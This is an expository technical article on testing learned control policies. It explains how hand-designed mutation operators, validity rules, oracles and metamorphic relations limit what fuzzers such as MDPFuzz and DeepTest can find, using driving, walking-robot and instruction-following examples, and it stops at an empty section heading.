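# Hand-designed mutation operators and metamorphic relations as limits on testing learned policies

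## What a test of a learned policy is made of

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training, such as a neural network that steers a car or keeps a two-legged robot upright. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and comes to favor the actions that led to more reward. No programmer wrote the rule, and engineers can learn very little about it by reading the network's weights, so they test it by running it in many situations and judging what it does.

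Someone who knows the task usually writes the mutation operators and metamorphic relations for a test of a learned policy by hand. Mutation operators turn an existing situation into a new one, for instance by moving another car closer. Metamorphic relations specify how the policy's behaviour should change when the situation changes, and testers use them when nobody knows what the right behaviour would have been. The test can therefore only find failures in situations that some operator produces and that a metamorphic relation covers.

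### A drive down the highway

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) built a simple driving game. The policy's car starts at one end of a two-lane highway and has to reach the other end without hitting anyone. Traffic is fast in the left lane and slow in the right. The other cars never change lane or speed, but they may enter or leave the road at random.

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, each a list of numbers describing one moment; on the highway, a state could hold the lane, position and speed of every car. A is the set of actions, and the game has five: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, do nothing. T gives the transition probabilities. T(s, a) is the probability distribution over the next state when action a is taken in state s, and it does not depend on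 anything that happened before s. R is the reward, here −100 points for a crash and +100 for reaching the end of the street. The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that arrive late. In this game it is 0.95, so 100 points are worth only about 30 after 24 steps, which is roughly what the best drive earns.

A policy π is a function from states to actions. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the neural network usually outputs a probability for each possible action, and the agent (the policy acting in its environment) takes the most likely one. An episode is one complete run, from the start until success, failure or a time limit. The environment configuration is the list of values that set where and how an episode starts.

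After 20,000 training episodes, the policy that Eniser and colleagues trained averaged 21 points out of a possible 30 or so. That average could come from a few crashes or a lot of slow driving. It doesn't show which traffic causes the trouble, which is what a test is meant to find out.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose the tester starts with a configuration in which the agent is in the right lane, a slow car is 40 metres ahead, and a fast car is coming up on the left. A mutation operator moves the slow car five metres closer, which produces a new test input that the tester can mutate again. Fuzzing repeats this process many times, with a rule for keeping the inputs that look promising. MDPFuzz, an early fuzzer for policies, works this way.

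Before running the new input, the tester has to know whether it is valid, meaning that it can occur and that some policy could succeed on it. Two cars in the same spot fail the first condition, and a slow car one metre in front of a speeding agent fails the second, because no driver could avoid it. On a two-lane street, a few rules about distances might be enough to check validity. In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, a configuration has 66 numbers, and Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found it impractical to determine whether the task was feasible for each configuration because so many of the constraints are implicit. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, make the more general point that guaranteeing every generated test is solvable takes expert knowledge of the domain,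 since someone has to restrict the search to the right region.

Random events during an episode can decide its outcome, such as a car entering the highway at the wrong moment. Betten and colleagues therefore define a test case as a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes all the simulator's random events. Running policy π on x produces a trajectory τ, the full record of states, actions and rewards. If the policy always takes its most likely action, the same test gives the same trajectory every time.

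The last part of a test is the oracle, which decides whether the observed behaviour counts as a fault. Betten and colleagues write it as a function O(x, π) that returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. There are too many cases for a person to judge each one. In twelve hours on one server, plain random testing by Kang and colleagues ran about 445,000 episodes of BipedalWalker, a game in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and about 2,400 episodes of the much slower CARLA. The oracle therefore has to be a program, and someone has to write down in advance what it checks.

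### When a crash is nobody's fault

Traffic, rather than a fault in the policy, causes some highway crashes. If a fast car closes the left lane just as a slow one blocks the right, the agent may crash whatever it does. The obvious oracle, which counts every crash as a fault, is objective and easy to apply, but it is wrong in this important class of cases.

Eniser and colleagues express the distinction in terms of probabilities. Let p(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state s. The policy has a fault at s if some other policy π′ is less likely to fail from there (p(π′, s) < p(π, s)). Ruling out a fault is difficult because the tester needs to know the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s. A tester who could compute that for every state would have little use for the policy under test.

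This is a version of the oracle problem, which software engineers met long before learned policies: for many programs, nobody has an independent, practical way to tell whether an output is correct. Counting every crash as the policy's fault can produce a large error. Eniser and colleagues also tested LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on its legs, and searched for a way out of the states where their policy had crashed. At least half of those failures were unavoidable. Of their three games, only the highway was small enough for an exact oracle, so in most tasks a tester who counts crashes cannot tell how much the unavoidable ones inflate the count.

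Fixing the random events makes the question easier but doesn't fully answer it. If π crashes under one key and another policy would have survived under the same key, the crash was avoidable in that run. But π may still have chosen the action with the better odds. Moving left could be right in nine traffic patterns out of ten and fatal in the tenth, and a test with a single key might sample only the tenth.

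### Relations between two runs

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Checking a single answer is hard if the network is large. But if the network is undirected, the shortest path from a to c must be as long as the shortest path from c to a, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the lengths without knowing the correct one. If they differ, the program has an error.

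The general form is a metamorphic relation. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, define it for a program P and two inputs x and y:

for all x and y: rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

A metamorphic relation consists of a relation rᵢ between inputs and a relation rₒ between outputs. Whenever the inputs satisfy rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy rₒ. The original input is the source test, and the changed input is the follow-up test.

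Suppose a program P computes the sine. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), where π is the number and not a policy, the input relation is y = π − x and the output relation is P(x) = P(y). In degrees, 28 and 152 form such a pair, and both sines are about 0.4695. If the program returns 0.4695 for one and 0.4812 for the other, a tester without a table of sines can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which. Terragni (2026) stresses in *From Untestable to Testable* that a person defines the relation once and a machine can then apply it to any number of generated pairs.

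For the input relation on the highway, let x be a configuration and let y be the same configuration with one car ahead of the agent removed, both run with the same random events. Let P(x) be the whole episode run from x. The output relation is that if the agent reaches the end of the street from x, it must also reach the end from y. The agent could repeat on y every decision it made on x, and with one car fewer those decisions still lead to the end. Removing a car is an example of a relaxation, a change that makes the task no harder. If the agent succeeds on x and crashes on y, the crash on y was avoidable, so this relation identifies the run that went wrong, which the sine relation does not.

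The argument depends on the other cars in the game keeping their lane and speed whatever happens, so that removing one doesn't affect the rest. In real traffic, a faster car might use the gap to move into the agent's path, and the agent could then crash if it repeated its old decisions. Someone who knows the environment has to notice this before trusting the relation.

Even a sound relation is only a necessary condition for correctness, so a violation proves a fault but a pass is weak evidence that the program is correct. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). A policy that crashes in every configuration also satisfies the highway relation, because the relation applies only after a success. Gross and colleagues add that testers can often find plenty of relations for a system, but many reveal hardly any faults because they cover trivial properties or set too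 loose a criterion for a violation.

### Two meanings of mutation

The word "mutation" has two uses in this literature. It can mean a change to a test input, such as moving the slow car five metres closer. In mutation testing, the tester instead damages the policy, or the process that trains it, and keeps the test inputs the same. For example, cutting the highway agent's training from 20,000 episodes to 2,000 would be a mutation, and the undertrained agent would be a mutant.

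Mutation testing checks how well a test set detects faults by planting some on purpose. If a set of configurations does not distinguish the mutant from the healthy agent, it would probably miss a similar accidental fault. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a test set's mutation score as the share of planted faults it detects.

People must also design these operators. Early ones for reinforcement learning made changes such as deleting a neuron from the network's input or output layer, which is easy to program but not a mistake that developers are likely to make. To find real mistakes, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, analysed 2,787 posts from developer forums and code repositories. They sorted the faults into a taxonomy (a badly chosen discount factor, for example, or too little training), derived 15 operators from it and implemented eight.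 The tester must still decide when a mutant counts as detected, or "killed", which is difficult because two training runs of the same unmutated agent differ by chance. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) compared several definitions and found that the choice can change whether a given mutant counts as killed.

From here on, "mutation operator" without further comment means a rule that changes inputs.

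### Where a person decides

Even the simple highway test involves seven decisions, all of which also appear in published experiments, often in a line or two of the set-up.

| Decision | On the highway | A published choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables to mutate | Positions of other cars, perhaps their speeds | 63 of CARLA's 66 numbers (Kang and colleagues) |
| Ranges | How near another car may start | Lunar surface raised only up to a safe height (Eniser and colleagues) |
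| Step size | Metres per mutation | One small change per comparison (Eniser and colleagues) |
| Validity rule | No overlaps, no hopeless starts | New cars only at a safe distance from the agent (Eniser and colleagues) |
| Failure condition | Collision, perhaps lateness | Collision, or no arrival within 200 steps, in CARLA (Kang and colleagues) |
| Relation | Fewer cars must not turn success into a crash | Smoother ground must not make a walking robot fall (Eniser and colleagues) |
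| Tolerance | How much worse counts as worse | Any rise in the crash rate, estimated from 50 runs (Eniser and colleagues) |

Some of these affect which failures a test can find or what it counts as a failure, even though they look like bookkeeping. In MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, Kang and colleagues mutated the starting position but held the starting velocity fixed to exclude starts that they considered invalid. Their tests therefore cannot find a failure that occurs only at another starting velocity. In CARLA, the 200-step limit means that a cautious driver who arrives at step 201 gets the same verdict as one who hits another vehicle.

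Eniser and colleagues point out that if the follow-up task is much easier than the source, a policy that managed the source will almost never fail the follow-up, so testing the relation reveals no failures. They therefore kept each change small. The size of the change is a matter of judgement, as is how different two test states must be for both to be worth keeping. They set this minimum distance at 3.6 for the highway, after looking at pictures of the states, and at 0.6 for LunarLander.

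The tolerance is the easiest of the seven to overlook, because a relation like sin(x) = sin(π − x) needs only a tiny one to allow for rounding. It matters more for a policy in random traffic. Suppose an agent crashes 10% of the time both with and without the extra car. If each rate is estimated from 50 runs, the two estimates will typically differ by about five percentage points by chance, so a rule that flags any difference will raise false alarms. A wide tolerance prevents them but hides small faults. False alarms can be common where behaviour is harder to compare than crash or no crash. Terragni reports a manual check of 937 violations by language models in which only about 62% were real faults, partly because two outputs can differ and both be acceptable. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which applies five relations to robots that act on camera images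 and verbal instructions, leaves automatic calibration of its thresholds to future work, so for now a person tunes them.

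## Why mutation operators have to be designed for each task

Designing a mutation operator means choosing the variables to change, their ranges, the step size and the validity rule. The search algorithm that uses the operator can be general. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) used one fuzzing algorithm to test driving policies, an aircraft collision avoidance system, a team of game agents and a walking robot, but it still needed a separate operator for each simulated task.

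### The MDPFuzz loop

MDPFuzz needs only the states that the policy passes through and the total reward for the episode, not the policy's internals. A run begins with two hours of random sampling, which fills a pool with starting states, or seeds.

For each seed, MDPFuzz estimates how strongly the outcome depends on small changes to the start. It adds a small random change Δ, runs the policy from both starts and computes

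sensitivity = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δ‖

where r and r_Δ are the two total rewards and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change. If a change of size 0.5 lowers the reward from 20 to 12, the sensitivity is 16. If the reward only drops to 19, the sensitivity is 2. A policy whose reward jumps around near some start is probably fragile there, so MDPFuzz selects seeds with probability proportional to their sensitivity. It would pick the fragile seed in this example eight times as often as the other.

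MDPFuzz then mutates the selected seed with random noise, checks that the result is a legal starting state and runs a fixed-length episode from it. If the policy crashes, MDPFuzz saves the starting state as a failure. If not, the starting state can still join the pool if the policy earned less reward than it did from the original seed or if the episode went through unfamiliar states.

Measuring unfamiliarity is the hard part. Comparing a new episode with each earlier one took Pang and colleagues 54 seconds per episode in a driving task once they had stored 1,000 episodes. MDPFuzz instead uses two Gaussian mixture models, which add up bell curves to describe where earlier data lie densely and where they are sparse. One model covers single states and the other covers pairs of consecutive states. Because the next state in a Markov decision process doesn't depend on anything before the present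 one, these two are enough to give the density of a whole sequence:

p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) · ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t), with t running from 0 to M − 1

A low density means that few earlier episodes followed a similar sequence. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz keeps its initial state and updates the models. The update raises the sequence's density to 0.048, so similar episodes no longer count as new. The calculation takes a quarter of a second regardless of the pool's size.

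| Step | General part | What someone supplies for each task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample starting states | Repetition for two hours | The contents of a start and their ranges |
| Estimate sensitivity | The formula | A small random change of the right type |
| Select a seed | Everything | Nothing |
| Mutate and validate | Almost nothing | Noise, limits and validity checks |
| Run the episode | Recording of states and reward | A link to the simulator and an episode length |
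| Detect a crash | Nothing | The crash condition |
| Score novelty | Both mixture models | The numbers that describe a state |
| Keep or discard | The two comparisons | A reward that is low when things go wrong |

The novelty score is the most elaborate of the fuzzer's general parts, but it may not be needed. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rewrote the fuzzer and found at least as many faults without the score in all seven tasks. The mutation operator can't be dropped, because without it the fuzzer has no new inputs to run.

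Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the original code had a separate copy of the fuzzer inside each task's program, which made it hard to add a new task. Kang and colleagues report that moving a later fuzzer to a new environment often takes substantial redesign, retraining or manual tuning, because environments differ in their observations, actions and crash conditions. In their review, Mazouni and colleagues conclude that mutation-based frameworks are general in principle but require domain expertise in practice.

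### What the operators change

The three benchmarks that Kang and colleagues used for their comparison of fuzzers show how much the inputs differ.

| Benchmark | Values in an input | Values mutated | Reason for fixing the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | 2: position and velocity | 1: position | To avoid invalid starts |
| BipedalWalker | 15, including terrain | 15 | Nothing fixed |
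| CARLA | 66: route, weather, the agent's car, other vehicles | 63 | None given |

For MountainCar, the paper's example of an invalid start is a car at the bottom of the valley with zero velocity. This is odd, because in the paper's own description the car has to climb out from the bottom. The restriction comes from two earlier studies and may have a better justification than the one given, but a tester who wanted to know whether velocity could safely vary would have to work that out from the physics of the game.

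In MDPFuzz, the mutation operator for BipedalWalker can change all 15 values, but it restricts how they change. The values stand for types of ground, such as flat stretches, steps, pits and stumps, so the operator adds random whole numbers to them, since a fraction wouldn't correspond to any type of ground. Its designers also had to know enough about the walking robot to add two rules. The operator keeps the first 20 frames flat so that the robot doesn't fall immediately, and it puts a flat piece between any two hurdles so that a good policy can get past them.

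In their description of CARLA, Kang and colleagues don't identify the three fixed values or explain why they are fixed. They refer to earlier studies for the settings, but those settings vary. The original MDPFuzz operator changes the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and Mazouni and Gotlieb count 406 input values for that version of the task. An operator written for 406 values would need rewriting for the 66-value version, although the simulator is the same.

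### The knowledge behind each choice

Designing a mutation operator partly depends on knowing the task's physical limits. Pang and colleagues, for example, tested a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Their operator adds noise to the positions and speeds of the aircraft but keeps every speed below 1,100 feet per second, which they give as the normal range for this system. Without that limit, repeated noise would eventually produce speeds that the system was not meant to handle.

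The operator's designer also needs to know what counts as a failure. Pang and colleagues argue that every mutated start in CARLA is solvable because the agent's car begins at rest and the simulator prevents other vehicles from causing a crash. A policy could always avoid a collision by staying put. This argument works because MDPFuzz counts only collisions as failures in CARLA. Kang and colleagues set a 200-step limit, so a car that stays put fails. A start with the road completely blocked would be valid in the first study but not in the second, so a tester who changes the failure condition has to reconsider which inputs are valid.

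The right step size for a mutation depends on the variable's units and range. Pang and colleagues draw the noise for vehicle positions in CARLA from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A change of 1 moves a car one metre if the unit is a metre, but would turn it about 57 degrees if applied to an angle in radians. Gross and colleagues let the starting force in LunarLander vary from −1,000 to 1,000 in each direction, so a change of 1 would be one two-thousandth of the range and would hardly matter.

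A mutation step that is too small wastes episodes. In the MDPFuzz code for BipedalWalker, someone had disabled the lines that made sure a mutated input differed from the original, and Mazouni and Gotlieb estimated that about 20% of mutations changed nothing. Restoring the lines made no difference to their results on this task. If the step is too large, the new input has little in common with the seed, so the seed's sensitivity is not evidence about it and the fuzzer might as well sample at random.

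### How quickly random changes become invalid

Suppose an operator changes 63 values at once, as one for CARLA might. Suppose also that each change has to meet one constraint, and that it does so with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the whole input is valid is

0.95⁶³ ≈ 0.04

so only about one input in 25 is usable. With 15 values the share would be 46%, and with a single value it would be 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator that works well on a small task can fail on a large one even if each individual change is quite safe.

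When only 4% of inputs are valid, discarding the rest takes little time if a simple rule can identify them, but much more if the tester has to run an episode to check each one. At that rate, fewer than 100 of the CARLA episodes that Kang and colleagues ran in their twelve hours of random testing would have started from a valid input.

Real constraints aren't independent, because they share variables. A hundred vehicles form 4,950 pairs, none of which may overlap, and moving one vehicle affects 99 of them. The terrain in BipedalWalker is small enough to calculate the effect of this dependence. Suppose 15 pieces of ground are each chosen at random from four equally likely types, one flat and three hurdles, and no two hurdles may be adjacent. Each of the 14 neighbouring pairs is then acceptable with probability 7/16. If the pairs were independent, about one sequence in 106,000 would be valid.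 The true figure is about one in 2,700, because a single flat piece makes the pairs on both sides of it acceptable.

The dependence helps in this case, but it can also hurt. If each of 63 constraints holds with probability 0.95, the share of valid inputs could be anything from 0 to 95%. It is 95% if the same inputs violate every constraint. It is zero if every input violates at least one constraint, which is possible because 20 separate groups of 5% are enough to cover all inputs. To find the share, the tester therefore has to know how the constraints interact or measure it directly.

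Constraints can also split the valid inputs into separate regions. For example, an operator that moves a car forwards or backwards by about a metre at a time can't get it from behind a parked truck to in front of it, because the positions in between overlap with the truck and the validity check rejects them. If the policy fails only when the car is in front of the truck, fuzzing that starts with the car behind it will never find the failure. An operator that swaps the two vehicles would solve this, but someone has to think of it.

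Building validity into the operator is often better than filtering the results. In BipedalWalker, inserting flat ground between hurdles avoids generating thousands of random sequences to find one that has it. This works only if the designer can state the constraint. For CARLA and for Coop Navi, a game in which three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, Pang and colleagues also relied on the simulator's own check of each start. Passing that check doesn't prove that any policy could complete the task from there. Pang and colleagues say they confirmed that all their mutated starts were solvable, but Mazouni and colleagues describe the consistency checks in MDPFuzz as arbitrary. The criticism seems fair for CARLA at least, where Kang and colleagues judged individual checks impractical and used a second policy instead.

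MDPFuzz avoids another set of constraints by mutating only the start of an episode. If an operator moves a car in the middle of an episode, the new state may not follow from the one before it. DeepCollision and MORLOT, two other methods for testing driving systems, change conditions such as weather or traffic during the drive. According to Mazouni and colleagues, both need hand-coded rules to keep the changes realistic, such as a limit on how quickly the weather can change. With DeepCollision, intervening too often also sometimes led to chaotic traffic.

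### Putting the new state into the simulator

Testers can use a valid input only if they can make the simulator start from it. Many reinforcement learning simulators share an interface whose main functions are `reset`, which begins an episode, and `step`, which carries out one action. Gross and colleagues point out that most of these interfaces don't let users define the starting conditions. Their tool Gimitest lets users do this by wrapping both functions in a class named `GTest`.

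With the wrapper in place, a call to `reset` runs a test, a configuration, the original reset, a second test and a second configuration, in that order. The tester fills in the four hooks around the original reset by writing a version of `GTest` for the task. The `step` function has similar hooks, so the tester can also change the environment between two actions. For LunarLander, Gross and colleagues used the configuration after the reset to set the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft, and they kept the landscape the same in every episode.

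Gimitest controls when this code runs, but the tester has to write it. `GTest` includes functions that read or change an attribute of the environment by name, but to use them properly, the tester has to know the name and what depends on that attribute. For example, if a simulator stores a car's position and its distance to the next car separately, changing only the position creates a state that could never occur. Gross and colleagues haven't yet studied environments that rely on third-party simulators such as CARLA, where a ready-made interface would save the most work.

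Mistakes in this part of the code can affect an experiment's results. In Coop Navi, the original MDPFuzz program stored a reference to the simulator's current state in the pool instead of a copy. The stored starting state therefore changed during the episode, and the pool filled up with final states, from which new episodes tended to end almost at once. The program also computed the slightly changed starting states for the sensitivity estimate but never reset the simulator to them. When Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed both errors, the fuzzers ran fewer than half as many tests in the same time. The novelty score had appeared to help, but after the fixes the fuzzer did better without it.

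A test may not be repeatable even when its starting state is set correctly. In CARLA, vehicles choose a direction at random at intersections, and as far as Mazouni and Gotlieb know, a tester can't fully control this. MDPFuzz's sensitivity estimate can therefore count randomness in the traffic as fragility in the policy.

### Images and instructions

Adding noise makes sense for positions and speeds, but it has no obvious equivalent for the layout of a city. Pang and colleagues decided against mutating roads or buildings because a person would have to prepare templates and the method would become less general.

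Camera images consist of numbers too, but random changes to the pixels rarely produce another plausible scene. Testers have therefore used changes such as added rain or fog. DeepTest, an early tool for driving networks, makes such a change and checks that the network's output stays roughly the same. This assumes that the weather doesn't alter the right decision. Light rain might not, but fog thick enough to hide the road should make a driver slow down, and DeepTest would report that correct behaviour as a fault. Mazouni and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee that these changes preserve the meaning of the image, so false alarms are likely. DeepRoad, a related tool, learns to generate the weather effects. Its users first have to collect images of the same driving situations in different weather, and they still have to assume that the generated weather preserves the meaning of the image.

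Mutating a position in a simulator doesn't require this assumption. Moving a car five metres closer may well change what the agent should do, but the simulator can still detect whether the cars collided. The outcome of a whole episode is also more informative than a single decision. Pang and colleagues forced a driving policy to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. Doing this in one frame out of 100 caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and doing it in half the frames caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs. A changed image that leads to one bad steering decision may therefore do no harm.

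Written instructions need different operators again. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanTest, a fuzzer for agents that navigate buildings by following plain-language instructions. These instructions are the test inputs. A language model writes the first ones from room and object labels in 3D scans of real buildings, using prompts that Chen and colleagues designed for the purpose. When choosing which instructions to mutate, CanTest favours those with a high feedback score, which combines evidence of failure with evidence of an error in a specific ability such as perception or memory.

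CanTest has two mutation operators and uses a feedback score to choose between them. Mild mutation makes a small change in meaning and is meant to preserve the part of the instruction relevant to the failure. Aggressive mutation makes a larger change to send the agent along different routes and expose other weaknesses.

The tester again has to choose a step size, but instructions have no unit like the metre. Replacing "kitchen" with "bedroom" changes one word and sends the agent somewhere else, while rewriting the whole sentence might leave the route unchanged. Whether a mutation is valid also depends on the building. If a mutation turns "the green door" into "the brown door" and the building has no brown door, the agent can't succeed. If there are two brown doors, the agent may reasonably choose the wrong one and be marked as failing because the instruction was ambiguous. The room and object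 labels help to prevent these problems, but only if they are accurate and the mutated instruction still agrees with them.

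## Why metamorphic relations for policies are hard to write

The simplest metamorphic relation for a policy is that its behaviour should hardly differ between two related situations. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest on this idea. For example, adding rain or blur to a camera image should hardly change the steering angle.

### How much the steering may change

Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had done well in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online school. The networks received camera images from a recorded drive and output a steering angle between −1 and 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees.

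The strictest relation would require exactly the same angle before and after the change. A car can safely tolerate small variations, so this would raise many false alarms. The relaxed version in DeepTest is

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

where θ̂ᵢ is the human label for image i (the right angle according to a person) and θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the changed image. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number that the tester chooses.

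Tian and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.06 for a network named Chauffeur. If λ is 1, the tolerance is √0.06 ≈ 0.24, or about 6 degrees. If λ is 5, it is √0.30 ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. With the larger tolerance, Chauffeur could turn the wheels more than halfway to their limit on a straight road, where the correct steering angle is 0, and still pass. The smaller tolerance would catch this, but it would also flag errors no larger than those the network often makes on unchanged images.

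The choice of λ has a large effect on the number of violations, which this table gives for all three networks together:

| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Simple changes (blur, brightness, rotation and so on) | Fog | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 removes 99% of the rain violations, but the counts don't show how many of those were real faults. Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 violations reported at λ = 5 by hand, including 820 from combined changes, and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms. That low rate is unsurprising, because false alarms should be rare with a tolerance of 14 degrees. The check also couldn't find missed faults, because those would be among the images that DeepTest didn't flag.

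The inequality allows larger errors from less accurate networks. Epoch, with a mean squared error of 0.10, can be off by almost 18 degrees at λ = 5 and still pass. The network's angle for the original image doesn't appear in the inequality, so Chauffeur could steer 12 degrees left in clear weather and 12 degrees right in the rain on the same straight road without violating the relation. DeepTest also needs a human label for every image, although the point of metamorphic testing is to do without a known right answer.

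Tian and colleagues filtered the simple image changes they used. Rotating an image by 30 degrees may well alter the right steering angle, so they kept only the types and strengths of change that left the network's average error close to its original value. This removes many unsuitable changes, but it can also hide a serious fault. If a network did badly on every slightly rotated image, its average error would rise and the filter would discard the rotations that exposed the fault.

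### Comparing decisions and comparing episodes

The DeepTest relation is step-level, meaning it applies to single decisions. A trajectory-level relation, like the highway relation about removing a car, compares whole episodes. The networks in DeepTest chose steering angles for recorded images, so a bad angle had no effect on the next image. When a policy acts in an environment, each action changes what happens next, which makes step-level relations much harder to justify.

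One problem is that a different action may be just as good. An agent behind a slow car on the highway can slow down or, if the left lane is empty, move left, and it can reach the end of the road either way. A policy that gives these actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 may switch between them after a trivial change to the input. The agent could also speed up and then move left in one run, but move left and then speed up in the other, and end up in almost the same place after two "inconsistent" decisions. Once the runs have diverged, the agent is in different states at each step, so it isn't clear which decisions the tester should compare.

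A policy can also correct a deviation. Pang and colleagues forced a driving policy to change its steering from 0.02, which is almost straight, to 0.5, a right turn. The car returned to normal within a few frames. They argue that oracles for policies should therefore look for concrete and severe outcomes, such as collisions. Their main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which extreme steering in random frames seldom caused a collision.

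This experiment may make inconsistent decisions look safer than they are. Errors in random frames and random directions partly cancel out, whereas a policy that misreads a wet road will probably make the same error frame after frame. At ten frames per second, ten consecutive frames of full left steering last a second, long enough to leave the lane at highway speed. A step-level relation would be violated ten times whether the errors were scattered or consecutive, so the number of violations doesn't distinguish the harmless case from the dangerous one.

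In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) use step-level relations without treating every inconsistency as a fault. They first extract rules from the policy's own decisions, such as a Pac-Man rule to avoid going north when there is a wall to the north. They then use a metamorphic relation to rotate the rule by 90 degrees, which gives a new rule to avoid going east when there is a wall to the east. Finally, they run the policy again and force it to obey the new rules. If the average reward rises significantly, the policy had learned the right decision in one situation but not in the related ones. If it doesn't, they don't count the inconsistency as a weakness.

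Tappler and colleagues wrote the relations by hand, which they say is generally necessary. In six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the resulting rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. For five driving tasks, they wrote relations that swap left and right or apply a rule about one car to another. The random rules did better in three of these tasks. On the main highway task, the random rules revealed a weakness 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the handwritten relations.

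Tappler and colleagues suggest that the driving relations may not describe the tasks well, or that the policies generalise well but have other problems. The first explanation seems plausible because left and right are often not equivalent on a road. In the highway game of Eniser and colleagues, the left lane is fast, so mirroring "move left to pass a slow car" would have the agent overtake in the slow lane. In Pac-Man, by contrast, a wall blocks the way equally in every direction.

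### Faults without a crash

An oracle that checks only for collisions misses policies that reach the goal safely but inefficiently. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a non-optimal decision as a sequence of actions that completes a task when another sequence could have done so with less time, less energy or fewer steps. In one example, a household robot needed 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when given an additional intermediate goal.

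Their four relations all say that a change must not make the task cheaper:

- sending the agent towards another place first
- replacing one of its actions and letting it plan again from there
- making the goal stricter, for example "pick up the pillow" instead of "find the pillow"
- changing irrelevant details of the scene, such as the furniture's material

These relations avoid much of the trouble with DeepTest's tolerance, because the follow-up run shows that the source run was wasteful. If the robot gets from its starting point to the toilet in 113 steps by way of another place, a source run that took longer used more steps than it needed. In simulated homes, Wu and colleagues found that four planning models violated the relations in 31.9% of tests on average.

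Whether all of these violations are faults depends on what the agent could have known. Suppose a robot is looking for a toilet in an unfamiliar house with two doors, each ten steps away in opposite directions. The toilet is behind the left door in 80% of such houses. Trying the left door first takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 steps on average, and trying the right door first takes 26, so the best policy goes left first. In the other 20% of houses, this policy takes 30 steps, while a detour to the right door would have taken ten. It therefore violates the first relation, even though no policy could do better on average without more information.

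The definition also counts a saving of one step in 367. A tester who doesn't care about one step again has to choose how much waste to tolerate.

For driving systems, the mutation operator must also fit this kind of relation. *Decictor* (2024) describes a tool that searches for non-optimal driving decisions by adding and removing other road users, under a constraint meant to keep them from interfering with the original drive. In a comparison of mutation methods, random changes without this constraint produced the fewest valid mutations (69.2%) and revealed the fewest non-optimal decisions.

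### More rain, lower speed

A correct policy can violate a metamorphic relation that sounds like common sense. For example, suppose the highway game also had rain, and a tester proposed that more rain should never make the agent drive faster. If y is the same configuration as x with more rain, the relation is v(y) ≤ v(x), where v is the agent's average speed.

Suppose the agent starts in the right lane at 30 metres per second, 25 metres behind a car doing 15. If the agent only brakes, with deceleration a, the gap shrinks by 15²/(2a) metres before the two speeds match. On a dry road with a = 7 m/s², this is 16 metres, so the agent can brake and follow the other car. On a wet road with a = 3.5 m/s², it is 32 metres, so braking alone would not prevent a crash.

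In the rain, the agent therefore has to move left. If a fast car is 40 metres behind in that lane, travelling at 35 m/s, the agent also has to speed up to 35 m/s, because the other cars in this game never change their speed. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², this takes two and a half seconds, and the fast car gains only about six metres. The agent reaches the end safely in both runs, but it spends most of the wet run driving more than twice as fast as in the dry one. A careful driver would have left a longer gap in the rain, but the configuration fixes the gap before the policy takes its first action.

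Restricting the relation to an empty road would remove the counterexample, along with every situation in which this agent could crash. Even then, a policy that ignored the rain would pass, because equal speeds satisfy the relation. Requiring the speed to drop by, say, 10% would catch that policy, but it would also flag one that already drives slowly enough in dry weather to be safe in the rain. To choose between these versions, the tester needs to know what speed is safe in the rain, and a tester who knew that could check the speed directly.

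Comparing outcomes avoids some of these difficulties. For example, if the agent reaches the end in heavy rain, it should also reach it in light rain. This is a relaxation, and *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind rely on hand-designed relaxations.

### Robots that follow instructions

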